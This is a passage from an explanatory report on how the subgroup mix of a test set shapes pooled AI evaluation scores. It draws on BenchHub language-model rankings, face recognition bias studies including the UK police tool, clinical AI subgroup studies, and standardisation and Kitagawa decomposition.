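Researchers can measure the effect of the mix directly by drawing several test sets from the same pool of questions, such as BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions in 10 languages. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which introduces BenchHub, uses a language model to label each question by subject and required skill. The labels are necessary because a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its mix. Among the English questions, 65.1% fall outside their benchmark's stated subjects. For example, ToolBench, a test of how models use software tools, includes questions that require knowledge of old basketball rosters. The subject labels were right for 87.1% of the questions in a validation set, so about one question in eight may be in the wrong group.

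The researchers scored 15 open-weight models on simulated test sets of 1,000 questions, with 100 simulations. They chose the questions in four ways: at random, stratified by subject, in the subject proportions of MixEval, and in those of Chatbot Arena. MixEval is a benchmark designed to resemble real user queries, and Chatbot Arena is a site where users compare models' answers. All of these can serve as general tests, but their subject mixes are very different. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MixEval but only 25.5% of Chatbot Arena.

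The gap between a model's highest and lowest average scores across the four mixes was 3.39 points in English and 4.95 points in Korean, averaged over the models. The English gap calculated from the paper's table of scores is slightly larger, at about 3.7 points. The next table shows six of the stronger models in English, with their ranks among all 15 in brackets.

| Model | Random | Stratified | Chatbot Arena mix | MixEval mix |
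|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.4% (1) | 70.4% (1) | 72.7% (2) | 72.0% (1) |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.6% (2) | 69.3% (2) | 74.4% (1) | 70.7% (2) |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.3% (3) | 64.2% (3) | 67.2% (4) | 66.0% (5) |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.4% (4) | 63.8% (5) | 66.8% (5) | 66.7% (3) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 67.3% (5) | 64.0% (4) | 67.8% (3) | 65.3% (6) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 66.2% (joint 7) | 62.9% (7) | 65.8% (joint 6) | 66.1% (4) |

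Qwen3-30B takes first place from Qwen3-Next-80B under the Chatbot Arena mix, apparently because it scores 9.6 points higher on technology. Qwen3-Next-80B scores 2.5 points higher on humanities and social science and leads on art, sports, culture and social intelligence. In a test with only technology and humanities questions, Qwen3-30B would come first if more than 21% of the questions were on technology. In Korean, the same three models lead in the same order under all four mixes.

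To test whether ranks changed, the researchers compared each model's ranks under every pair of mixes, which gave 90 comparisons per language (15 models times six pairs). The ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of the English comparisons and 54.4% of the Korean ones. These percentages depend on the number of simulations, because more simulations can detect smaller shifts, so they are evidence that the mix affects ranks but not that the effect is large. For the 15 average scores in English, the rank correlation between the random mix and the Chatbot Arena mix is about 0.98, and between the random mix and the MixEval mix it is about 0.96. Most of the changes are swaps between models with similar scores.

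A mix tailored to one use can also lead to a questionable choice of model. For a legal chatbot, the researchers gave equal weight to questions on law, questions that require reasoning and questions with free-form answers. Qwen3-30B came first with 70.7%, ahead of Qwen3-Next-80B with 69.8%. On the law questions alone, however, Qwen3-30B scored 63.8%, behind Qwen3-Next-80B with 66.8% and Llama-3-70B with 67.7%. Two-thirds of the weight was on reasoning and free-form questions that could come from any field, so a developer who cares most about legal knowledge would need a different mix.

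### When the choice of average changes a ranking

*GENEB*'s ranking of genome models barely depends on which average is used, even though its task categories are uneven in size. This might seem to contradict the BenchHub experiment. Of GENEB's 100 tasks, 30 concern histone modifications (chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA) and 22 concern promoters (the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), while two of the 13 categories have only one task each. The effective number of categories is 6.0. Relative to their average, the category sizes vary more than MMLU's.

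The score for each task is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for random guessing. Both of GENEB's overall scores are averages over tasks, so the covariance identity holds with tasks in place of cases, even though the coefficient is not an average over cases. Switching between the two averages moved a model's score by only 0.009 on average. The models' unweighted averages range from 0.298 to 0.605, so a shift of that size rarely changes a model's rank. The same five models lead under both averages, although two of them swap places.

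GENEB's rank correlation of 0.988 is close to the 0.98 and 0.96 in the BenchHub experiment. In both studies, reweighting leaves most of the ranking intact but can still reorder close competitors. As with a model upgrade, switching averages changes model A's lead over model B only if the lead within each group is related to the group's size.

If models A and B both lose 5 points because hard groups gain weight, their order stays the same. Scores often fall together like this. When BenchHub replaced random sampling with stratified sampling, 14 of the 15 models scored lower in English. B overtakes a leading A only if the change in weights reduces the gap by more than A's whole lead. If A is better than B in every group, no choice of weights can put B ahead.

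Language models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others. Xie and colleagues correlated models' scores for each pair of MMLU subjects and found a median correlation of 0.916 and a minimum of 0.489. About 98% of their models were community-made variants of a fairly small set of base models, so the correlations may be different for models that companies built independently. Xie and colleagues still conclude that raw totals are not a fair summary when subjects differ so much in size. They propose estimating each model's ability in every subject and combining the estimates into an overall score that counts each subject once.

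Specialised models are more sensitive to how scores are averaged. The largest shift in GENEB was 0.044, for Evo-1-131K, a model trained only on the DNA of prokaryotes such as bacteria. Twelve of the 13 categories test functions of eukaryotic genomes, such as those of animals and plants. The model's scores vary widely between categories, and it does worse when each category has equal weight.

A stable ranking also doesn't identify the best model for a particular group. Enformer ranks near the middle overall in GENEB but is the best of the 40 models at predicting enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. No model wins more than 20 of the 100 tasks, and 16 models win at least one. Among BenchHub's language models, 29.5% of pairs switch order between science questions and questions on art and sports.

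The mix of test questions matters for decisions based on a fixed threshold, even when the ranking of models is stable. In the BenchHub experiment, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% on random English samples and 60.9% on stratified ones. A company that required 65% before using a model would accept this one only if it tested on the random samples.

### Questions about bias and hazards

Safety-related questions can be so rare in a general test that they have almost no effect on the score. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* finds that fewer than 0.30% of MixEval's questions concern values or alignment, a category that covers value judgements and opinions. At that share, a test set of 1,000 questions would have at most three, and a model that got them all wrong would lose no more than 0.3 percentage points.

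Models with nearly equal overall scores can differ greatly on questions about bias. On random English samples from BenchHub, Llama-3-70B scored 67.4% and Gemma-3-12B scored 66.4%. On the questions labelled as being about bias, Llama-3-70B scored 82.8%, the highest of any model, and Gemma-3-12B scored 62.8%. Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral, scored 40.6% overall and 5.1% on bias. A wrong answer is not always a biased one, because the scoring also marks a response wrong when it can't find a final answer in it. But a score of 5.1% calls for an investigation, and a reader who saw only the overall score wouldn't know that one was needed.

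A benchmark that consists entirely of safety tests can have the same problem if its hazard categories differ in size. For example, a test might contain 1,000 harmful requests in ten categories, including 20 requests for help with biological weapons. One model helps with all 20 and with 10 others. A second model refuses all 20 and helps with 30 others. Both have a pooled failure rate of 3%, although the first has no effective safeguard against one of the most dangerous kinds of request.

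Averaging over the ten categories would make the first model look worse, because its complete failure in one category would add 10 percentage points to its average failure rate. But if biological weapons and insults were each a category, the average would give them equal weight. Neither group sizes nor equal weights account for how much harm a failure could cause. An evaluator who wants the score to reflect harm has to choose weights based on harm or set a separate limit for each hazard.

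## Face recognition, speech and medicine

When the groups in a test set are groups of people, a group's size and the model's performance on it are often linked. Developers usually split one dataset into training and test sets, so a group that is rare in the test set is also rare in the training data. Training usually adjusts a model to lower its average error over all training cases, so a group with 5% of the cases has about 5% of the influence. The model also has few examples from which to learn what is distinctive about that group. If small groups score badly for these reasons, the pooled score is higher than the typical group's score.

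### Gender Shades

An early demonstration concerned software that labels a photographed face as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. They first looked at two existing face datasets and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for age and gender classification.

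They therefore built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave the final label for each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. They classed types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The table gives each product's error rate on the parliamentarians by group, and each group's share of the people in the three datasets.

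| Group | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error | Share of parliamentarians | Share of IJB-A | Share of Adience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% | 21.3% | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% | 23.3% | 20.2% | 44.6% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 30.3% | 59.4% | 41.6% |
| **Everyone** | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% | | | |

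All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, who were about a fifth of the parliamentarians but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. IBM's error rate differed by 34.4 percentage points between its best and worst groups.

Buolamwini and Gebru's figures for IBM and Microsoft behave like ordinary error rates, although the paper defines error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the fraction of a classifier's "female" or "male" labels that are wrong. Weighting the four group rates by the groups' shares of the sample gives the reported totals of 12.1% for IBM and 6.3% for Microsoft. For Face++ the weighted sum is 9.2% instead of the reported 10.0%, so its figures are a poor choice for further calculation.

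Suppose IBM's product had the same four error rates, but the test set had IJB-A's mix. The pooled error would be

$$0.044 \times 34.7 + 0.160 \times 12.0 + 0.202 \times 7.1 + 0.594 \times 0.3 = 5.1\%$$

The total error rate falls by more than half, from 12.1% to 5.1%, although the product still misclassifies more than a third of darker women. With Adience's mix, the total would be 6.6%. The mix also changes which group accounts for the most errors. Darker women account for 61% of IBM's errors among the parliamentarians but only 30% under IJB-A's mix, where darker men account for 38%. A developer who used IJB-A's mix and addressed the most frequent errors first would start with darker men instead of darker women.

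IBM's actual error on IJB-A would probably have been higher than 5.1%. The parliamentarians posed for official portraits, whereas the IJB-A photographs vary in pose, lighting and expression, and Buolamwini and Gebru expect more errors on such images. The calculation changes only the mix of subgroups, to isolate its effect.

Differences in photo quality could also have produced the gaps, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African members, who included both lighter and darker people and whose portraits had consistent lighting and pose. They found the same pattern. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker women and made no errors on men or lighter women.

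The study can't establish that the failures occurred because some groups were rare in the training data, since none of the companies disclosed that data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may not be the whole explanation, and that the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a man or woman. The Face++ results are consistent with this. Its lowest error rate was on darker men, at 0.7%, so a shortage of dark-skinned faces alone would not explain its 34.5% error rate on darker women.

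Skewed test sets were normal in face recognition at the time. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs that researchers treated as a gold standard, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One well-known system had a published accuracy of 97.35% on it. If the 16.5% of people who were not White made up the same share of the test cases, the system's accuracy on them could have been as low as 84%.

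### The search tool of the UK Police National Database

A much more recent test concerns software that British police use every day. Officers use it to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, with photographs taken of people in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the collection at about 19 million images and the number of searches at around 25,000 a month. The software, made by Cognitec, returns a list of similar faces. A trained operator and then an investigating officer have to check any match before anyone acts on it.

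The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software. The government published the laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, in December 2025. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. There were 98 Asian volunteers (53 women and 45 men), 111 Black (60 and 51), 168 White (82 and 86) and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The testers placed the volunteers' photographs among about 180,000 real custody images, roughly 30,000 of each sex from each of the three main ethnic groups.

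They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this database and 3,914 for people who were not. Any face the software returns in the second kind of search is wrong, and the search counts as a false positive if at least one returned face has a similarity score above a chosen threshold. With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but the software then returns faces whether or not the person is in the database. Raising the threshold removes wrong faces but also some right ones.

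| Result | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positives, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| False positives, White | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| False positives, Asian | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| False positives, Black | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
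| False positives, Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| False positives, Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate for Black volunteers is itself a pooled score that hides a larger difference, between 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, and it depends on the proportion of each. It would be 1.4% if men made up 89% of the Black volunteers, the same proportion as among Black people in the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory cites.

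The ratios between groups are less reliable than the differences. At 0.80 the Black rate is more than 130 times the White rate, but the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if there were only a single false match. One more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly. At 0.70, where false positives are common in every group, the Black rate is 4.4 times the White rate. The difference at 0.80 can't plausibly be explained by chance (p < 0.001).

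How the groups rank also depends on which kind of error matters. At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for White volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. Asian volunteers were the easiest to find at 0.90, even though their false positive rate at 0.80 was a hundred times that of White volunteers.

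#### The threshold in use

Neither the Home Office nor the police have said which threshold the police use. According to the Home Office, the tool finds the right person at the operational setting in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. The Home Office gives no false positive rates for this setting, and says only that the software is more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

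In the published results, the software found only 97.4% of people in the test images at a threshold of 0.85, so a setting that finds over 99% must use a lower threshold. Its pooled false positive rate would be above 0.2%, and at least 2.7% if the threshold is 0.80 or less. The 99% figure is also pooled, but pooling hides little here, because at 0.80 the software found between 97.9% and 99.6% of people in every group tested. The large differences between groups are in false positives, for which there is no operational figure.

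#### An illustration with census shares

The test had far more Asian and Black volunteers than a random sample of the population would, so the pooled rate of 2.7% describes only the volunteers. The next table illustrates what the pooled rate would be if the people in police searches matched the census for England and Wales. The three groups make up 95% of the population, so their shares are rescaled to add up to 100%.

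| Group | Share of searches | False positive rate at 0.80 | Contribution to pooled rate | Share of all false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.0% | 0.04% | 0.03 points | 5% |
| Asian | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0.39 points | 60% |
| Black | 4.2% | 5.5% | 0.23 points | 35% |
| **Pooled** | 100% | 0.66% | | |

The pooled rate falls to 0.66%, about a quarter of the test's 2.7% and about a fifth of the unweighted group average of 3.2%. Although this rate is low, Asian and Black people, who make up 14% of the searches in this illustration, account for 95% of the false positives, by the formula for a group's share of the errors.

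The same reweighting barely affects how often the software finds the right person. At a threshold of 0.90, the pooled rate is 91.9% among the volunteers and 91.8% when the groups are weighted by census shares. The White rate at that threshold is close to the average of the three groups.

The mix of people in real searches doesn't match the census either. In the arrest figures, 85% of people are men and 69% are White men. Weighting the six groups' rates by these figures gives a pooled false positive rate of about 0.55% at 0.80. Asian men would account for about 70% of the false positives, although they are only 7% of the arrests. Black women, who have the highest rate, would account for 18% of the false positives and are 1% of the arrests. The 70% is rough because the rate for Asian men comes from only 45 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

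A false positive directly harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the searched picture. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted the wrong candidates by group. Most belonged to the same group as the person in the searched picture. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates were Black women and 4% were White men. When each group's share of searches matched its census share, Black women were 15% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, although they make up about 2% of the population.

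The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect the lists more than the algorithm's bias does. This is true of the lists as a whole, but the chance of a false match in any one search depends on the group and the threshold, not on the other searches.

#### What police and government did next

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the government published the test, according to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups. But the share of searches with a potential match dropped from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

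The drop is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the lost matches were correct. On the test images, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 lowers the rate of finding the right person by 2.4 points and removes nearly all the false positives. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. On blurred images from real investigations, correct matches have lower similarity scores, so a high threshold would reject more of them.

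When it published the results in December 2025, the Home Office relied mainly on the manual checks. Police reissued their training and guidance, and the government asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the tool. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it about the bias earlier. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, knew of no individual case of harm but attributed this more to luck than to design.

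The government had also bought replacement software from Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the laboratory found settings at which it was highly accurate, with no significant variation between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of thresholds, the new software found the right person every time and made no false positives in any group. Updating the old software might also have helped. Police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was available, and its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

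The Home Office had expected the replacement to be in operation in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026) says forces will be able to introduce it from 2027. The government also announced a new watchdog and a requirement for independent bias testing of any such technology.

The inspectorate published its findings a week later, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's coverage of them. The tool was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence, and some acted on matches without checking them enough. The government relied mainly on manual checks to address the unequal false positive rates, so these lapses do the most harm to the groups with the highest rates.

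### Speech recognition

Developers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. When they pool the recordings, each speaker counts in proportion to the words they said, so a dialect can have little weight because few of its speakers took part or because they said little. A report that breaks the results down by language can still miss a dialect that the software handles badly, because the dialect's speakers are grouped with everyone else who speaks the language. Word error rates can also exceed 100%, since software can add words that nobody said. A small dialect group can therefore do worse than the lower limit on a group's accuracy, which assumes an error rate of at most 100%.

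### Does more data help a small group?

If models do badly on some groups because those groups are rare in the training data, adding data on them should help. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with intensive care records from 12 US hospitals, each with more than 2,000 patient records. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 records and tested them on 400. They then added 1,000 records to the training data, from the same hospital or another, and measured how accuracy changed for each ethnic group.

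Adding data from the same hospital generally improved accuracy, both pooled and by group, as the simple account predicts, but there were exceptions. Data from elsewhere had mixed effects. At one hospital, every added source raised pooled accuracy and accuracy for White and Black patients, but accuracy for patients in the category "Other" nearly always fell. At another, pooled accuracy and accuracy for White patients rose, but accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell significantly, even when the new records came from their own hospital.

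Tan and colleagues then looked for a rule that would predict which data help a group. Three plausible rules failed:

- Raising a group's share of the training data had no significant relationship with the change in its accuracy, for any group.
- Adding only records from the group itself did not reliably help more when there were more of them.
- Records that resembled the hospital's own patients did not reliably help more than records that didn't.

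Noise may be part of the explanation. Only 5% of patients at the second hospital were Black, or about 20 people in a test set of 400, so a change in the result for one patient moves the group's accuracy by 5 points. With so few patients, a moderate benefit from increasing the group's share of the data could go unnoticed. The experiments are better evidence that a group's share is a poor guide to which data to add than that the share has no effect.

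The choice of source did matter. For Black patients, the best source raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average, the median source raised it by 0.6 points, and the worst lowered it by 4.1 points. The measure that best tracked these changes was the difference between how often a model predicts an outcome in a group and how often the outcome occurs there. If 10% of a group's patients die and a model predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions must be wrong. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 100% minus this difference. New records help when they bring the model's predicted rate closer to the group's true rate, and can lower accuracy when they come from a hospital where the group's death rate is very different.

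Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment at a hospital in Boston, treating elective, urgent and emergency admissions as separate sources and predicting deaths in hospital. Adding emergency records to a model for urgent admissions raised accuracy by 1.6 points for White patients and lowered it by 4.2 points for Black patients and 1.8 points for Hispanic patients. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. The urgent records included only 17 Black and 16 Hispanic patients, so the size of the drops for these groups means little, but the example shows that overall accuracy can stay almost the same while accuracy rises for one group and falls for others.

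### Groups that nobody recorded

Evaluators can only compare groups they can identify. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the US come with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% report on age groups. Even good records may omit whatever causes a model to fail.

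Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, using a collection of 223,228 images with unusually detailed records. Its accuracy was 87% on the 22,281 test images overall, but ranged from 80% to 94% across 17 recorded groups, defined by features such as age, sex, race, body mass index, other diseases and the angle of the X-ray.

Then they used an algorithm to form groups without these records. A general-purpose image model converted each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. The algorithm grouped images with similar descriptions and similar predictions from the heart model. It learned the groups on one set of images, then assigned the test images to them without using the correct answers. This produced 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 images, with accuracies from 61% to 92%. The smallest group is 1% of the test set, so it barely affects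 the pooled accuracy.

The gap more than doubled, from 14 points to 31, but most of the increase comes from one group, whose 61% accuracy is 15 points below the next lowest. The model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly every image in this group, and its accuracy was about 61% because about 61% of the patients had one. The algorithm uses the model's predictions to form groups, and here it mostly collected positive predictions. It is useful to know that about four in ten positive results in this group are wrong, but the group doesn't identify a kind of patient. Without it, accuracy ranges from 76% to 92%, which is only slightly wider than the range for the recorded groups.

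Accuracy hides a more serious failure in one discovered group, which consists largely of men with a high body mass index. The model's accuracy there is 89%, higher than its overall accuracy, but it detects only 10% of the enlarged hearts. Few patients in the group have the condition, so a model can reach high accuracy by nearly always predicting that the heart is not enlarged. Across the discovered groups, the fraction of enlarged hearts that the model detected ranged from 10% to 98%, compared with 39% to 60% across the recorded groups.

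Bissoto and colleagues used the hospital records to find what the images in each group had in common. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of tubes and other devices distinguished the groups more than sex or ethnicity did. Some groups had no recorded feature that explained them. For example, two groups of patients with support devices look much the same in the records, yet the model detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other.

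The researchers suggest using even an unexplained group to decide which patients to send to a specialist instead of relying on the model. They also noticed many pacemakers in the group with the second-lowest accuracy, and retrained the model with a method that lowers the error of the worst group. The average of its accuracies on sick and healthy patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement could be due to chance. The retraining didn't require any pacemaker labels.

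## Comparisons that reverse when the mix differs

When two systems handle different mixes of cases, the one with the lower pooled score may be the better system, and it can even be better in every group.

### Two averages with different weights

Suppose two developers each test their own system on 1,000 cases. System X gets mostly easy cases and system Y gets mostly hard ones.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Pooled score |
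|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90% of 900 | 50% of 100 | 86% |
| System Y | 95% of 100 | 60% of 900 | 63.5% |

Y leads by 5 points on easy cases and by 10 points on hard ones, but its pooled score is 22.5 points lower:

$$X: \; 0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 50 = 86 \qquad\qquad Y: \; 0.1 \times 95 + 0.9 \times 60 = 63.5$$

X's pooled score comes mostly from easy cases, and Y's comes mostly from hard ones. The gap between their pooled scores therefore reflects the difference between easy and hard cases more than the difference between the systems.

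In Simpson's paradox, named after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, a relation that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger fraction of known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the fraction was larger in China. The overall comparison reversed because old people made up a larger share of Italy's cases.

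A reversal can happen only if the groups differ in difficulty and the systems have different mixes. Even then, no mix could put Y behind if its worst group score were above X's best, because a pooled score always lies between a system's lowest and highest group scores. Here a reversal is possible because Y's 60% on hard cases is below X's 90% on easy ones. A less lopsided mix than the one in the table is enough to cause it. If 10% of X's cases are hard, Y falls behind once hard cases make up more than about 26% of its own.

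### Standardisation

One repair, called standardisation, is to apply the same mix to both systems. The evaluator chooses a share $v_g$ for each group and recomputes each system's average as $\sum_g v_g\, s_g$. With equal shares, X scores 70% and Y scores 77.5%.

| Mix applied to both systems | X | Y | Y's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, 10% hard (X's mix) | 86% | 91.5% | 5.5 points |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 70% | 77.5% | 7.5 points |
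| 10% easy, 90% hard (Y's mix) | 54% | 63.5% | 9.5 points |

Y wins under any mix, by between 5 and 10 points.

Health statisticians have long used this method to compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations. Katanoda, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Age Standardization in Health Statistics*, trace the idea to 1844 and show how much the chosen mix can matter. One Korean county had the country's highest breast cancer rate when statisticians used the age mix of Korea's population in 2000, but ranked 12th when they used the 2020 mix, even though the county's cancer rates at each age were the same in both calculations. Korea's median age had risen from 31.8 to 43.7 between those years.

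Katanoda and colleagues recommend a standard mix that resembles the target population, but they note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer still uses a world standard from the 1960s. The agency's analysis found that a newer standard made no significant difference to the relative risks between populations, and switching would have meant recalculating earlier results. An AI developer faces a similar choice when its users change. Updating the mix makes the latest score more relevant, but the developer then has to recompute the old scores before comparing them with the new one. The developer should choose both the groups and the mix before seeing the results.

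Standardisation reduces precision. Half of X's standardised score comes from only 100 hard cases, so its standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 1.0 for its pooled score. If X had no hard cases, standardising its score to a mix that includes them would require guessing how X would have done on them.

### Kitagawa's decomposition

Standardisation gives a fair comparison but doesn't explain the original 22.5-point deficit. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, write out her formula, which splits a difference between two pooled rates into a part due to the group rates and a part due to the mix. In the notation used here, with superscripts for the two systems, it is

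$$\text{pooled}^Y - \text{pooled}^X = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{w_g^X + w_g^Y}{2}\,(s_g^Y - s_g^X)}_{\text{performance}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{s_g^X + s_g^Y}{2}\,(w_g^Y - w_g^X)}_{\text{mix}}$$

The first part weights Y's lead in each group by the average of the two systems' shares. Both averages are 50% here, so it is

$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 10 = +7.5 \text{ points}$$

The second part multiplies the difference in shares by the average of the two systems' scores, which is 92.5% on easy cases and 55% on hard ones:

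$$-0.8 \times 92.5 + 0.8 \times 55 = -30 \text{ points}$$

Y gains 7.5 points from better performance and loses 30 because it faced harder cases, which leaves it 22.5 points behind. The performance part always equals the lead after standardisation to the average of the two mixes, so it matches the 7.5 points in the middle row of the table above.

Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which keeps X's mix and X's scores as the baseline. Y's better performance adds 5.5 points on X's mix, and moving X to Y's mix subtracts 32 points. The interaction adds the remaining 4 points, because Y has more hard cases and its lead is larger on them. The two-part version splits the interaction equally between its two parts. Neither version is more correct, so a report should state which one it uses.

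The method needs only group scores and group shares. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that an outsider can therefore apply it to published results without access to individual cases.

### Why a shared test set prevents a reversal

When both systems answer the same cases, they have the same shares $w_g$, and the mix part of the decomposition is zero. What remains is

$$\text{pooled}^Y - \text{pooled}^X = \sum_g w_g\, s_g^Y - \sum_g w_g\, s_g^X = \sum_g w_g\,(s_g^Y - s_g^X)$$

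The shares are never negative and add up to one, so the pooled difference is a weighted average of the group differences and lies between the smallest and the largest of them. So if Y leads in every group, it also leads in the pooled score.

The shares still decide the winner when different models lead in different groups. With two groups, if X leads by $a$ points in the first and Y leads by $b$ points in the second, X wins overall when the first group's share is above $b/(a+b)$. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) compares 15 pairs of models on a benchmark in eight languages, and 7 of the pairs change order between languages. GPT-4o leads GPT-5.4 by 35.63 points in English and trails it by 11.25 points in Spanish. In a test with only those two languages, GPT-4o would win if English had more than 24% of the weight. This is not Simpson's paradox, because neither model is better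 in both languages.

The guarantee covers differences between plain averages. Some researchers instead compare odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Suppose half of the cases are easy and half are hard. Y scores 99% on the easy cases and 10% on the hard ones, while X scores 90% and 1%. Y's odds are 11 times X's in both groups, but only 1.4 times X's in the pooled results. Y still ranks above X, but the pooled ratio is far outside the range of the group ratios. The difference in accuracy is 9 points both in each group and overall.

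### Where mixes differ in practice

#### Tests in different languages

According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 76.1% of the questions in KMMLU, the Korean version of the MMLU exam, cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), whereas more than half of the English questions cover the humanities and social science. Suppose a model scores 70% on STEM questions and 85% on all others, in both languages. It would score 73.6% on the Korean exam. If STEM questions made up 40% of the English exam, it would score 79% there, and a reader might conclude that the model is worse at Korean.

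Standardising by subject would remove this 5.4-point gap, but not a gap that arises because, for example, the Korean physics questions are harder than the English ones. Removing that kind of gap requires using the same questions in both languages, with translations that don't change the difficulty.

#### Users who change over time

The mix can also change between two measurements of the same product, because people may give a system harder work as they come to trust it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this among the company's own researchers, who increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks to coding agents. The company groups tasks by how long they would take a person and reports a success rate for each group. From January to July, these rates generally rose in several groups.

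A pooled rate can hide progress in every subgroup. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 80% to 85% on short tasks and from 30% to 40% on long ones, while long tasks grow from 10% to 40% of the total. The pooled rate falls from 75% to 67%. Kitagawa's method splits this 8-point drop into a gain of 6.25 points from better performance and a loss of 14.25 points from the change in mix.

Changes in the mix don't always matter this much. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The acceptance rate for the agent Devin rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, even though new features, which are accepted less often than documentation, grew by 9.8 percentage points as a share of its work. They suggest that the rise may understate Devin's improvement, but the understatement is probably small. Across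 all agents, projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features, so even if the added features had all replaced documentation, the shift would have lowered Devin's pooled rate by only about 1.6 points.

The same study also shows that a lower pooled rate can reflect worse performance within subgroups. Devin's overall acceptance rate was 61.6%, against 77.9% for OpenAI's Codex. On bug fixes, Codex led by 83.0% to 45.6%. Devin did better on changes to tests, by 64.7% to 59.6%, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

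#### Systems that decline to answer

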